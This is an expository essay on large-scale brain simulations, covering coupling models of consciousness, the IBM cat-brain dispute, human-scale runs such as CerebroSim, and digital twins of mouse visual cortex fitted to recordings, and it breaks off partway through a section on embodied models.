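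A newer network separates the effect of coupling from the effect of input. Munn, Whyte and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal tunes neuronal avalanches across a directed percolation critical point*, arranged 4,900 two-compartment cells in a sheet, kept the statistics of their inputs fixed, and varied only the probability that apical input would trigger bursting. They measured how much the bursting fluctuates:

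$$\chi = N\left(\langle\rho^2\rangle - \langle\rho\rangle^2\right)$$

Here ρ is the fraction of the N cells bursting at a given moment, and the angle brackets are averages over time. Bursting increased steadily with coupling, but χ peaked at intermediate coupling. At weak coupling, bursts died out quickly, and at strong coupling the whole sheet burst together. At the peak, cascades of bursts came in all sizes. Their size distribution had an exponent of 1.27, very close to the theoretical value of 1.268 for a spreading process on the border between dying out and taking over.

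Munn and colleagues also reanalyzed recordings of 289 bursting neurons in an awake mouse, using pupil size as a sign of arousal. The fluctuations again peaked at intermediate to high arousal, while bursting kept increasing with arousal. The data come from only one mouse, but if the result holds up, and if integrated information peaks in the same range, then the strongest apical–somatic coupling would not be the most favorable for consciousness according to integrated information theory. Bachmann and colleagues propose that consciousness depends on this coupling, but that doesn't settle how much coupling is best.

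### How the models define perception

A mouse reports what it perceives through its behavior, but in the detection model of Whyte and colleagues, the report is a spike count that the researchers compare with a cutoff after the run. No cell in the network receives the result. In simulations of rivalry, an image counts as perceived when its cells fire at least 5 spikes a second more than the rival image's cells for over 250 milliseconds. Dehaene and Changeux use ignition as the criterion for perception.

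These are reasonable definitions for studying a mechanism. They let modelers show that thalamus-gated bursting, or long-range feedback, can produce the activity that accompanies reported perception in animals. This is useful to show because a proposed mechanism can fail in a simulation. But it doesn't show that the animal's brain uses the mechanism, much less that the program perceives anything. We take a mouse's response as a sign of experience partly because of everything else we know about mice, and that knowledge doesn't apply to a simulated spike count.

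Adding a decision stage to a circuit model wouldn't show that the model has experiences. *Metabotropic Glutamatergic Signaling Adaptively Controls Trans-thalamic Communication* describes a network of several thousand neurons with two-compartment layer 5 cells, higher-order thalamus and a separate cortical area for decisions. A choice made inside such a network is closer to what a mouse does, but it could still in principle occur without experience.

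### What 190 neurons can do

The whole-cortex simulation on Fugaku has millions of branching neurons but no active dendrites and no thalamus. The Whyte model has 190 neurons, and only its layer 5 cells have two compartments, but it includes the interaction between tuft and soma, the loop through the thalamus, and the dependence of one on the other. Neuron and compartment counts are therefore poor guides to which simulation comes closer to meeting a theory that requires these features.

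This also poses some difficulty for the theories, because if the mechanism were sufficient for consciousness, a program running on an ordinary computer might already be conscious. Whyte and colleagues avoid this problem by saying only that the loop may be *necessary* for perceptual awareness. Someone who thinks the missing part is scale would have to explain what more neurons add, since going from 180 to 2,000 cortical neurons didn't change the main results in the rivalry task.

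These networks are too small to represent some features of the brain. The Whyte model leaves out the upper-layer pyramidal cells, core thalamus and every cortical area but one, so it can't test whether the frontal cortex contributes to perceptual switches, as some evidence suggests. The Dehaene–Changeux network can ignite for only two stimuli, and it has no specialized systems for memory, speech or action to receive the information. According to workspace theory, the lack of these systems is a serious omission, and fixing it would require adding areas with different functions rather than more neurons in the existing columns.

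## Reading claims of cat-scale, mouse-scale and human-scale simulation

Announcements of very large brain simulations often describe their size by naming an animal. "Cat-scale" means that the number of model neurons or synapses is close to the number in a cat, usually in its cortex. The label doesn't indicate how the model neurons work or where their connections came from. The "human-scale" networks of 86 billion neurons resemble human cortex less, in some respects, than a network about 25,000 times smaller does.

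### What to look up

Eight facts are enough to judge most of these claims:

1. The number of neurons, and which part of the brain they represent.
2. The number of synapses per neuron, which is often missing but takes one division to work out.
3. The neuron model, and in particular whether it has dendrites.
4. The origin of the wiring, which may come from measurements, from statistics or from a random draw.
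5. Whether the synapses can change with experience.
6. How much biological time the program simulated.
7. The slowdown factor, together with the size of the machine.
8. Which recordings the builders compared the activity with, and how well it matched.

### A hundred billion neurons on 27 processors

Eugene Izhikevich finished a human-sized simulation in October 2005, three years before he and Edelman published their smaller thalamocortical model. By his own account, which Kulchenko reproduces in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, it had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses, or nearly 10,000 per neuron. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

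Izhikevich's network had a hundred billion neurons, roughly the number in a whole human brain, but it represented only the cortex and thalamus. *CerebroSim*, which describes a recent human-scale simulation, puts about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cortex. By that count, Izhikevich's network had about six times too many neurons for the tissue it modeled.

Sources differ on how the neurons were modelled. According to *large brain simulations*, the run used a simpler version of a model with multi-compartment cells, keeping the anatomy but dropping plasticity. In a comment on the blog Al Fin (2009), "Henry", apparently Henry Markram, calls them point neurons.

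Izhikevich reported alpha and gamma rhythms and moving clusters of active and silent cells, but did not compare them numerically with activity in a brain. One second is also very short for such a comparison, since it holds about ten alpha cycles and roughly one cycle of the slow oscillation of deep sleep.

TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity* reports that the simulation processed more than 10,000 terabytes of data, which 27 machines of that period could not have held in memory. The program must have recomputed the connections or read them from disk as it ran, and either would have made plasticity very awkward to simulate.

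### IBM's cat

In November 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation exceeding the scale of a cat's cortex. The headline figures were 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The detailed figures in Modha (2009) for the cat-sized network are 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, or about 5,300 synapses per neuron. The simulation ran on 147,456 processors.

Each neuron had a single compartment, and the synapses could change with experience. The network included a thalamus, and much of its wiring followed a statistical map from a detailed study of cat cortex. The team was still working to add distinct visual and motor areas joined by long-range connections.

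When the team stimulated the model, activity spread through its layers in a pattern they found "remarkably similar" to that seen in experiments. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods. These are reasonable checks, but many far smaller thalamocortical models pass them. One film showed the network responding to an image of the IBM logo, and Modha warned viewers that the network was not learning the logo.

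*First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), an announcement from IBM's partner Berkeley Lab, called the simulation "near real-time". But Modha put it at 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. A run that the team equated with 4.5% of the human cortex was 83 times slower, so simulating one minute would take almost an hour and a half.

IBM's earlier mouse and rat simulations ran only ten times slower than real time, but they used time steps of 1 millisecond, while the cat simulation used steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The shorter steps required ten times as many updates to every neuron, so the cat simulation was slower partly because it was more precise.

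### Markram's letter

A few days later Markram sent an open letter to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and copied it to reporters. Markram called the announcement a scam and a "mass deception of the public". IBM and Markram's institution had launched Blue Brain together in 2005, on an IBM supercomputer. Sebastian Seung writes in Scientific American that relations soured when Modha started a competing project at IBM.

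Markram's first technical objection, quoted in Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009), was that the model used point neurons, without branches or detailed ion channels. According to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, he wrote that simulating a billion interacting points was no big deal. The comment on Al Fin adds that the run wasn't even a record, since Izhikevich's had been 60 times larger, and that Izhikevich's hadn't simulated a human brain either.

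The closest IBM came to an answer was in what Modha's team had published before the letter. The team described its model neurons as "single-compartment" and "phenomenological", and said that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat". It presented the simulator as a tool for studying the dynamics of large networks and designing brain-inspired chips, and said that neuroscience did not yet show how to wire up a thinking system.

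So the two sides agreed on most of the facts. They disagreed about what a builder has to reproduce before using the word "cat", and an article in Scientific American described the dispute the same way. Markram was right that matching a neuron count doesn't reproduce a cat's cortex. The charge of deception is much weaker, because Modha had disclosed the simplifications that Markram complained about. But Markram had reason to worry about what the public would conclude. Two years later, Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, wrote that IBM had managed to "completely simulate" the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat.

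Seung thought that the letter also damaged Markram's own project, Blue Brain. He argued that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, so outsiders had no clear way to tell whether Blue Brain was any different. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) likewise observed that the quarrel had called all brain simulation into question. Seung accepted that Markram's model neurons were more faithful to biology than Modha's. But nobody then knew the wiring of any piece of cortex, and a simulation with faithful neurons may still produce wrong results if they are connected to the wrong partners.

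Seung's best example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, few enough for a laptop to simulate. When he wrote, biologists had already mapped the connections between them, but nobody had come close to simulating the whole nervous system because there were no good models of the individual neurons.

### One percent of a brain, or five

In 2013 researchers from Japan and Germany used the K computer in Kobe to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 6,000 per neuron. OIST, a Japanese university that took part, said this beat the previous record by 6% in neurons and 16% in synapses. That record was presumably IBM's, since Izhikevich's earlier simulation was far larger than both IBM's and the K computer's. The K team claimed the largest "general" network simulation, and any scientist could download its program, NEST, and use it for other models.

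According to the release, published by Medical Xpress as *Largest neuronal network simulation to date achieved using Japanese supercomputer* (2013), the team connected the neurons at random to test the software and the machine, and did not expect to learn anything about the brain. There was therefore no comparison with recordings to make.

The release described the network as 1% of the one in the human brain, while IBM had described a run of about the same size as 4.5%. The figures differ because the teams divided by different totals, so a percentage of "the human brain" means very little unless the reader knows the total used. IBM compared its run with the human cortex, which it took to have 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. On that basis, the K network would have been about 5%. The K team compared its network with the whole brain and apparently assumed about a quadrillion synapses.

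One second of activity took K 40 minutes to simulate, a slowdown factor of 2,400, compared with 4.3 million for Izhikevich's simulation. But slowdown factors depend heavily on the size of the computer, and K had 82,944 processors. Multiplying processors by time gives about 200 million processor-seconds for K and 117 million for Izhikevich, whose network had nearly 100 times as many synapses. This doesn't show that his program was better, because the two programs did different work on different hardware.

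### Eighty-six billion neurons

Two later simulations had as many neurons as a whole human brain. Lu and colleagues published the Digital Brain in 2024, and CerebroSim, which ran on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, followed in September 2026. The table lists them alongside the earlier runs.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | Almost 10,000 | 27 processors |
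| IBM, 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 5,300 | 147,456 processors |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | 82,944 processors |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 GPUs |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | 18,432 nodes |

The Digital Brain has been compared with data more extensively than earlier simulations were. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, explain that its builders developed a procedure for adjusting the model until it reproduced fMRI signals, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Pronold and colleagues also object that the model gives neurons in every area the same average number of inputs, and that this number is far too low.

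Too few inputs can change how a neuron behaves even when its average input is right. Suppose it has K independent inputs, each of strength J and each arriving r times a second. Then its total input has

$$\text{mean} \propto K r J, \qquad \text{variance} \propto K r J^2$$

If a modeler keeps a tenth of a neuron's inputs and makes each ten times as strong, the mean input stays the same, but the variance becomes ten times as large, so the fluctuations are about three times as big. Strengthening the synapses less and adding a steady current could preserve both the mean and the variance, but Pronold and colleagues warn that reducing the number of synapses is still likely to change how neurons' activity is correlated.

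CerebroSim's neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire cells with fixed synapses. The developers used MRI to set the number of neurons in each of about 20,000 small volumes of brain, and diffusion imaging to set how strongly the volumes connect. They then assigned the individual synapses at random. The low average number of synapses per neuron is harder to judge here than in a model of cortex, because about 70 billion of the cells are outside the cortex, and many cells in a real cerebellum have few inputs.

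CerebroSim's total number of synapses is easier to question. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) treats 35 trillion connections as about a tenth of those in the human cortex. That implies some 350 trillion in the cortex alone, more than three times what CerebroSim has for the entire brain. IBM estimated 200 trillion for the cortex, so the true number is very uncertain, but by either estimate CerebroSim is human-scale in neurons and well short of it in synapses.

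In CerebroSim's scaling tests, computing the neurons and synapses took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but the paper does not give the biological time simulated, so readers can't calculate a slowdown factor. In 2009, IBM predicted that a near real-time human-scale simulation might be possible by 2019.

The evidence that the activity is realistic is weak. The developers plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the touch cortex under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings. They describe the first as stable and the second as more irregular, but do not compare either with a patient's recordings. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals.

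### A hundred trillion synapses from a seed

Memory has always been the main obstacle to these records. Modha (2007) observed that synapses account for most of the memory, computation and communication, and allotted 16 bytes to each one in the rat-scale simulation. Its 448 billion synapses therefore needed 7.2 terabytes, which just fit in the machine's 8 terabytes of memory.

The K simulation allowed 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons. At that rate, CerebroSim's synapses would need

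$$10^{14} \times 24 \text{ bytes} = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes} = 2.4 \text{ petabytes}$$

The true requirement would probably be higher. The simulation on the K computer used about a petabyte of memory, four times what its synapses would take at 24 bytes each, because a simulator also needs tables for finding the right synapses when a neuron fires. CerebroSim's 18,432 nodes have about 10.6 petabytes between them, so 2.4 petabytes would fit. But only about 1.2 petabytes of that is fast memory, where the developers found it best to keep synapses.

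CerebroSim's developers offer a way to avoid storing the synapses. Their method uses a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. When neuron 7 fires, the program builds a seed from the neuron's number and a few other labels, and the generator returns a list of targets, each with a strength and a delay. The program delivers the spike to those targets and discards the list. The next time neuron 7 fires, the same calculation produces the same list.

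In a test on 144 nodes covering less than 1% of the brain's regions, this method cut memory use to 21.8% of the original, compared with 65% for a more compact index alone. The method requires some extra calculation at every spike, which the developers say has a negligible effect on running time.

Regeneration works only if the connections never change. Suppose that neuron 7's synapse onto neuron 1,204 grows stronger because the two often fire together. The new strength depends on the network's past activity, which isn't stored in the seed, so at the next spike the generator would return the old strength. A program could regenerate the targets and store only the learned strengths. Even at one byte each, these would take 100 terabytes, which is feasible, but the program would also have to store a list of new and vanished connections, and that list would grow with experience.

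For the same reason, a seed cannot replace a map of a particular person's synapses. The generator works only from statistics, so it cannot reproduce that person's actual wiring, and whatever they had learned through changes in their synapses would be missing. CerebroSim's developers give a different reason for leaving plasticity out, which is that biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

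Storing every synapse is still harder. Golosio and colleagues note that the Digital Brain doesn't store individual synapses either. Their own program stores them, and it ran a random network of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. They calculate that JUPITER, a European exascale supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

### Fewer neurons with all their synapses

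Pronold and colleagues instead kept the full density of neurons and synapses but reduced the area of cortex they simulated. Their model represents each of the 34 areas in one hemisphere of the human cortex by a column with 1 square millimeter of surface. The model has 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. That is about 12,300 synapses per neuron, more than in any network in the table.

The cells are again leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses, and random input replaces the missing parts of the brain, including the thalamus. Synapse density comes from electron microscopy of human tissue, and the connections between areas come from diffusion imaging. Where human data were missing, the team used rules derived from macaque data. Simulating ten seconds of activity took 15 minutes on 768 processor cores, 90 times slower than real time.

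When the synapses between the model's areas were only as strong as those within them, the areas hardly influenced one another. Pronold and colleagues strengthened the long-range synapses step by step and compared each version with single-neuron recordings from epilepsy patients and fMRI scans of 19 volunteers. At 2.5 times the original strength, the irregularity of the model's spikes matched the patients' almost exactly.

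The fMRI result was mixed. One measure of similarity between the model's pattern of correlations and the volunteers' rose from about 0.38 to 0.46 at this setting. Another, which ignores the absolute strength of the correlations, had risen to 0.47 at weaker settings but fell to 0.33 at this one. Pairs of volunteers average 0.59 on the first measure and 0.63 on the second, so on both measures the model resembles the volunteers less than they typically resemble each other. None of the larger simulations, except perhaps the Digital Brain, was compared with data in a way that it could fail this easily.

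Pronold and colleagues also repeated the experiment of adding one spike, in primary visual cortex. The extra spike altered the firing in every area within 50 milliseconds. Izhikevich and Edelman found that their network took 400 milliseconds to diverge, but they waited for a large difference in overall activity, while Pronold and colleagues looked for the first spike that appeared or went missing in each group of cells.

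## Testing a simulated cortex, and comparing it with networks fitted to brain data

A match with recordings is better evidence for a model if the modeler didn't use those recordings to build it. Otherwise the match may only show that the fitting worked. Modelers therefore set the parameters with part of their data and hold back the rest for testing. By this standard, the experiment that silenced layer 4 tested Isbister and colleagues' simulated cortex more fairly than the whisker flick did.

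The difficulty of the test also depends on which data the modeler holds back. Responses to a familiar stimulus on new trials are easy to predict, because the average response from earlier trials is already a good guess. Responses to new stimuli are harder to predict, and the effects of an intervention, such as switching off a class of cells, are the hardest, because the model must correctly represent which cells drive which.

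### Why the right averages can come from the wrong circuit

Average firing rates are a weak test because very different circuits can produce the same ones. Suppose a circuit has a group of excitatory cells and a group of inhibitory cells that fire twice as fast. In a very simple model, the two rates settle at

$$r_E = h + a\,r_E - b\,r_I, \qquad r_I = 2r_E$$

Here h is the drive from outside, a is how strongly the excitatory cells excite one another, and b is how strongly the inhibitory cells suppress them. Solving for the excitatory rate gives h/(1 − a + 2b).

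Let h be 5 spikes per second. One circuit has weak connections, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and the other has connections four times as strong, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. In both, the internal excitation and inhibition cancel, so the excitatory cells fire 5 times a second and the inhibitory cells 10. Doubling the outside drive doubles every rate in both circuits. A modeler who compared only average rates couldn't tell the circuits apart, even by testing both weak and strong stimuli.

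If the inhibitory cells fall silent, the excitatory rate becomes h/(1 − a), which is 6.25 spikes per second in the first circuit and 25 in the second. A modeler who had picked the wrong circuit would mispredict this rate by a factor of four. Real models have far more parameters than this one, and even in a single model cell, many combinations of ion channels can produce the same firing pattern.

The timing of a response gives some extra information. If inhibition lags slightly behind excitation, the strongly connected circuit overshoots more when a stimulus begins. Correlations between neurons help too. If N neurons each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average activity is

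$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

For 1,000 neurons, a correlation of 0.01 between pairs makes the variance of their summed activity 11 times what it would be without correlation. A network can therefore have exactly the right firing rates and still fluctuate far too much as a whole.

### What the State of Brain Emulation Report finds missing

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate a finished model. One is to compare its activity with recordings that weren't used to fit it. The other is to put the model in a simulated or robotic body and compare its behavior with the animal's. The first standardized benchmarks for brain models test only how well a model predicts future activity from past activity and a wiring map. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover behavior and responses to controlled interventions. They warn that passive recordings often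 can't determine a model's parameters, which is the problem with the two circuits above.

No method can yet record every spike in more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, can now record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, roughly a tenth of the total, but it is too slow to separate spikes that come close together. Voltage imaging can resolve single spikes, but only in tens of thousands of cells.

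Wiring maps have improved faster. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will be able to map ever larger brains while recording activity from only a small share of their cells. Electron microscope images also contain little information about receptors and ion channels, so a detailed image of an apical tuft may not show whether it has the calcium channels that BAC firing needs.

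Nobody yet knows which of these details a faithful model must include. Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing this in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals.

### How a digital twin of visual cortex works

Another approach is to train an artificial neural network to predict recordings of brain activity, without simulating the brain's circuitry. Researchers call such a network a digital twin, although it copies a brain's responses and not its parts. Zanichelli and colleagues would class it as a simulation rather than an emulation. They compare it to a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably produce a made-up answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention.

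*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the most prominent digital twin of mouse visual cortex. The researchers used calcium imaging to record from about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice as the animals watched natural videos. The mice had their heads fixed in place but could walk on a treadmill.

Most of the network is a shared core, which turns a video into 512 features that are useful for predicting many different neurons. It applies the same small filters across the image and over short stretches of time, and it has a memory of earlier frames. Each neuron then has its own readout, which consists of a position in the visual field and one weight for each feature. In outline, the prediction for neuron *n* at time *t* is

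$$\hat r_n(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{nk}\,F_k(x_n, y_n, t)$$

Here F_k is the strength of feature *k* at the neuron's position, and w_nk is the neuron's weight for it. One smaller part of the network uses eye tracking to compute what the mouse actually saw, and another takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze the core and, for a new mouse, fitted only the readouts and the two behavioral parts. This takes less data because the core has already learned what visual neurons have in common, so the new recording is needed only to fit how this mouse's neurons differ.

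To predict the response to a new stimulus, the program runs the stimulus through the core and applies each neuron's existing weights, with no further training. It can predict responses to a pattern of moving dots even if the training videos contained nothing like it, as long as the core's features pick up the pattern's edges and motion.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with a normalized correlation:

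$$CC_{\text{norm}} = \frac{CC}{CC_{\text{max}}}$$

CC is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. CC_max is the highest correlation a model could reach, given that a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus. If CC is 0.4 and CC_max is 0.6, the score is 0.67.

Less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse was enough for a median score above 0.65 across neurons on videos the network had not seen, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with artificial stimuli that no part of the network had trained on. For small drifting patches of stripes, 16 minutes of natural video was enough for a median score above 0.55, while training from scratch needed over an hour of video.

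The twin also reproduced the orientation preferences of individual neurons. Among the 11% of neurons most selective for orientation, the preferred angle in the twin differed from the angle measured in the mouse by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser cutoff that included 43% of the neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees.

One mouse's visual cortex was later imaged with an electron microscope, so Wang and colleagues could compare the network's weights for each neuron with the neuron's shape and location. From the weights, they could predict which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%) and which of 11 excitatory cell types it was with 32% accuracy (chance was 9%). In related studies, the weights helped to predict features of layer 4 cells' dendrites and which neurons had synapses with each other. So a neuron's responses carry some information about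 its anatomy, even though the network contains no dendrites or synapses.

Accuracy figures for twins can be misleading, because researchers may leave out neurons that their network predicts badly. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses twins of two visual areas in monkeys and keeps only neurons whose predicted responses had a correlation above 0.4 with their average recorded responses. This kept 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4, a higher area.

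### Twins of human brains

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that the model used over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people and accurately predicted responses to new stimuli and in new people. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents it as a digital twin of human neural activity.

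Stanford University announced a larger effort on November 2, 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Meta's data has less than an hour and a half per person, while Stanford's would have around 140 hours, so the data could show much more about how individuals differ. The project will combine high-resolution fMRI with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons. Private donors, including the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, are paying for it, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

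Neither method can record single neurons across the brain. A twin trained on this data might predict a person's brain scans very well, but the scans don't separate the activity of a tuft from that of its soma.

### Whether prediction explains, and whether it needs a body

On November 11, 2026, The Journal of Neuroscience published an exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), in The Transmitter, reports that they disagreed about whether a model that forecasts brain activity well can also explain it, and whether such an explanation must include the body. The Transmitter has also published essays on both questions.

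The main worry about prediction is that a network with so many parameters may never yield an explanation a person can grasp. *Why neural foundation models work*, published in The Transmitter, points out that we can use Newton's laws to explain to a child why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms. There may be no similarly short account of how a huge network's features relate to behavior.

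One reply is that theories have to be short only so that people can understand them. Hodgkin and Huxley reduced the spike to four variables, but a computer doesn't need that kind of compression. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* raises the possibility that accurate predictions could lead to new drugs without anyone understanding the model behind them. Wang and colleagues argue more modestly that a twin lets researchers run almost unlimited experiments on a computer and then check the most interesting results in an animal, which can lead to an explanation even if the twin itself doesn't provide one.

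Good predictions may well be enough for medicine, but they help less with consciousness. Theories of consciousness disagree mostly about which causes of brain activity matter, and a digital twin can predict that activity without reproducing its causes.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an earlier essay by Brunton and John Tuthill, argues that models of the brain should account for the body, using a video of a dead trout surging upstream toward a rock. The trout's body and the swirling water produce the movement without the brain, so a network trained to reproduce swimming could end up performing functions that the fish's brain doesn't. The essay also criticizes models in which signals run only from the eye to the cortex, since most of the input to the lateral geniculate nucleus comes from outside the retina, including from visual cortex.

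A defender of brain-only models can answer that researchers can usefully study parts of the brain one at a time, which the essay accepts. The mouse twin offers some support for this. Removing the part that tracks the eyes lowered its accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing running speed and pupil size lowered it by 2.8%. But these mice were watching a screen with their heads fixed, so they used their bodies unusually little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they modeled only passive viewing and want to extend the approach to freely moving animals. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen, 2026) proposes pairing animal experiments with "neuromechanical twins" that include both brain and body.

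Pupil size is a common sign of arousal, which dendritic integration theory links to apical–somatic coupling. The twin predicts nearly as well without pupil size, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a model handles arousal correctly. But the mice were awake throughout, and a recording that included sleep or anesthesia might give a different result.

### A new image, then a blocked channel

A twin fitted to a particular mouse can predict how one neuron in that mouse's visual cortex will respond to an unfamiliar photograph. The Allen Institute's biophysical model of V1 can also take any picture as input, but none of its neurons corresponds to a neuron in that mouse, so it can predict only how a class of cells tends to respond.

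Now the experimenter uses a drug to block the calcium channels in the apical dendrites and shows the photograph again. The twin has no calcium channels to block, and its training data don't show what happens without them, so its prediction stays the same. The experimenter could record from the mouse under the drug and retrain the twin on those recordings, but the twin would then be fitting the result instead of predicting it.

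In a network of cells like those of Hay and colleagues, the experimenter can set the density of these channels to zero. The calcium spike then disappears, and paired inputs that used to trigger three spikes should trigger about one. The details of this prediction could easily be wrong. Some of the parameter sets that Hay and colleagues accepted for BAC firing had none of one type of calcium channel, and others had a lot. A drug that blocked only that type would therefore have no effect in some versions of the cell and might have a large effect in others. Still, an experiment could show which versions are wrong.

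The Allen Institute's V1 model has passive dendrites, so it would do no better than the twin on this second question. None of the large models described so far does both tasks well.

The twin has a similar problem when a cell type is silenced. Its model neurons all get their input from the shared core and have no connections to one another, so deleting every layer 4 neuron changes nothing in layers 2 and 3. In living animals, silencing layer 4 pyramidal cells weakened responses in those layers. The twin also has no inhibitory neurons to silence, because the mice Wang and colleagues recorded for it had the glowing protein only in their excitatory cells.

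### Why accuracy doesn't supply the mechanism

Training changes the twin's parameters only to bring its predictions closer to the recordings. Wang and colleagues did this by minimizing

$$L = \sum_{n,t}\big[\hat r_n(t) - r_n(t)\ln \hat r_n(t)\big]$$

where r is the recorded activity. Nothing in this formula depends on how the network arrives at its predictions. Two networks with the same outputs get the same score, even if one has tufts and a thalamus and the other doesn't.

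Training on the recordings could not have forced the twin to reproduce the difference either, because Wang and colleagues imaged each neuron only six or seven times a second, while BAC firing depends on inputs arriving within milliseconds of each other. At that imaging rate, a burst caused by a calcium spike looks much like the same number of spikes with another cause. If apical–somatic coupling makes a neuron respond more strongly in some contexts, the twin may learn to predict the stronger response, but it will use filters and weights to do so. The twin is recurrent because it keeps a memory of earlier frames, but nothing in that part of the network represents the thalamus.

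Researchers have started to examine how closely the inside of this twin resembles a brain. *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) examines whether the twin's early filters, recurrent part and readouts have counterparts in the mouse visual system. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) concludes that the network processes stimuli differently from the mouse and calls it only a "partial digital twin".

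### Fitting channels by gradient descent

A hybrid model keeps the compartments, channels and synapses of a biophysical simulation but fits them to recordings by gradient descent. Chen and colleagues used the same method to train the V1 network on visual tasks. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer simulation software can compute the necessary derivatives by automatic differentiation.

Take one compartment with a leak conductance g and a steady input current I. Its voltage rises by I/g. With 0.2 nanoamperes and 10 nanosiemens (nS), the rise is 20 mV. If the real cell's voltage rose by only 16 mV, the model is 4 mV too high. The derivative is

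$$\frac{d}{dg}\left(\frac{I}{g}\right) = -\frac{I}{g^2} = -2 \text{ mV per nS}$$

so the program should raise g by about 2 nS. That brings the rise down to 16.7 mV, and further steps close in on the right value, 12.5 nS.

In a full model, the program traces the effect of every parameter through every time step. It can get all the derivatives with a few times the computation of one simulation, though it needs a lot of memory. Hay and colleagues' evolutionary search took half a million simulations to fit 22 parameters in one cell. But all-or-none spikes make gradient descent difficult here, as they did in the V1 network.

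Even with faster fitting, many parameter sets can give the same result. Suppose the 12.5 nS comes from two kinds of channel that have the same reversal voltage. Then 10 and 2.5 nS fit the recording exactly as well as 6 and 6.5 nS, and the program will return whichever combination is closest to its starting guess. Blocking the second kind of channel would distinguish these two cases, because the same current would then raise the voltage by 20 mV in the first case and 33 mV in the second.

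Apical calcium channels are harder to fit. If nothing in the training data opens them, changing their density doesn't change the error, so fitting leaves the density where the modeler first set it. A hybrid fitted to ordinary visual responses could therefore predict those responses well and still be wrong about BAC firing. To fit the density, modelers would need recordings in which the tuft and the soma receive strong input together, preferably with and without a drug that blocks the channels.

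## Giving a simulated cortex a virtual or robotic body

Researchers have given only a few cortical models a simulated or robotic body. Most of these models consist of point neurons and control one limb or none, and they rely on a lot of software between brain and muscle that doesn't model cortex.

### One turn of the loop

An animal's nervous system and body continually affect each other, and so do its body and its surroundings. Wang-Chen attributes behavior to these two loops together. Kuniyoshi, Kuriyama and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model*, built a small example with both. Their simulated mouse has one movable forelimb, with three joints and six muscles, which pushes and pulls a lever. The main brain model has 176,465 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in motor cortex, touch cortex, thalamus and the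 basal ganglia, structures below the cortex that help to control movement. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Layer 5 cells in motor cortex fire.
2. A program standing in for the spinal cord averages their firing rate and converts it into an activation between 0 and 1 for each muscle.
3. A physics simulator works out the forces and moves the limb and the lever.
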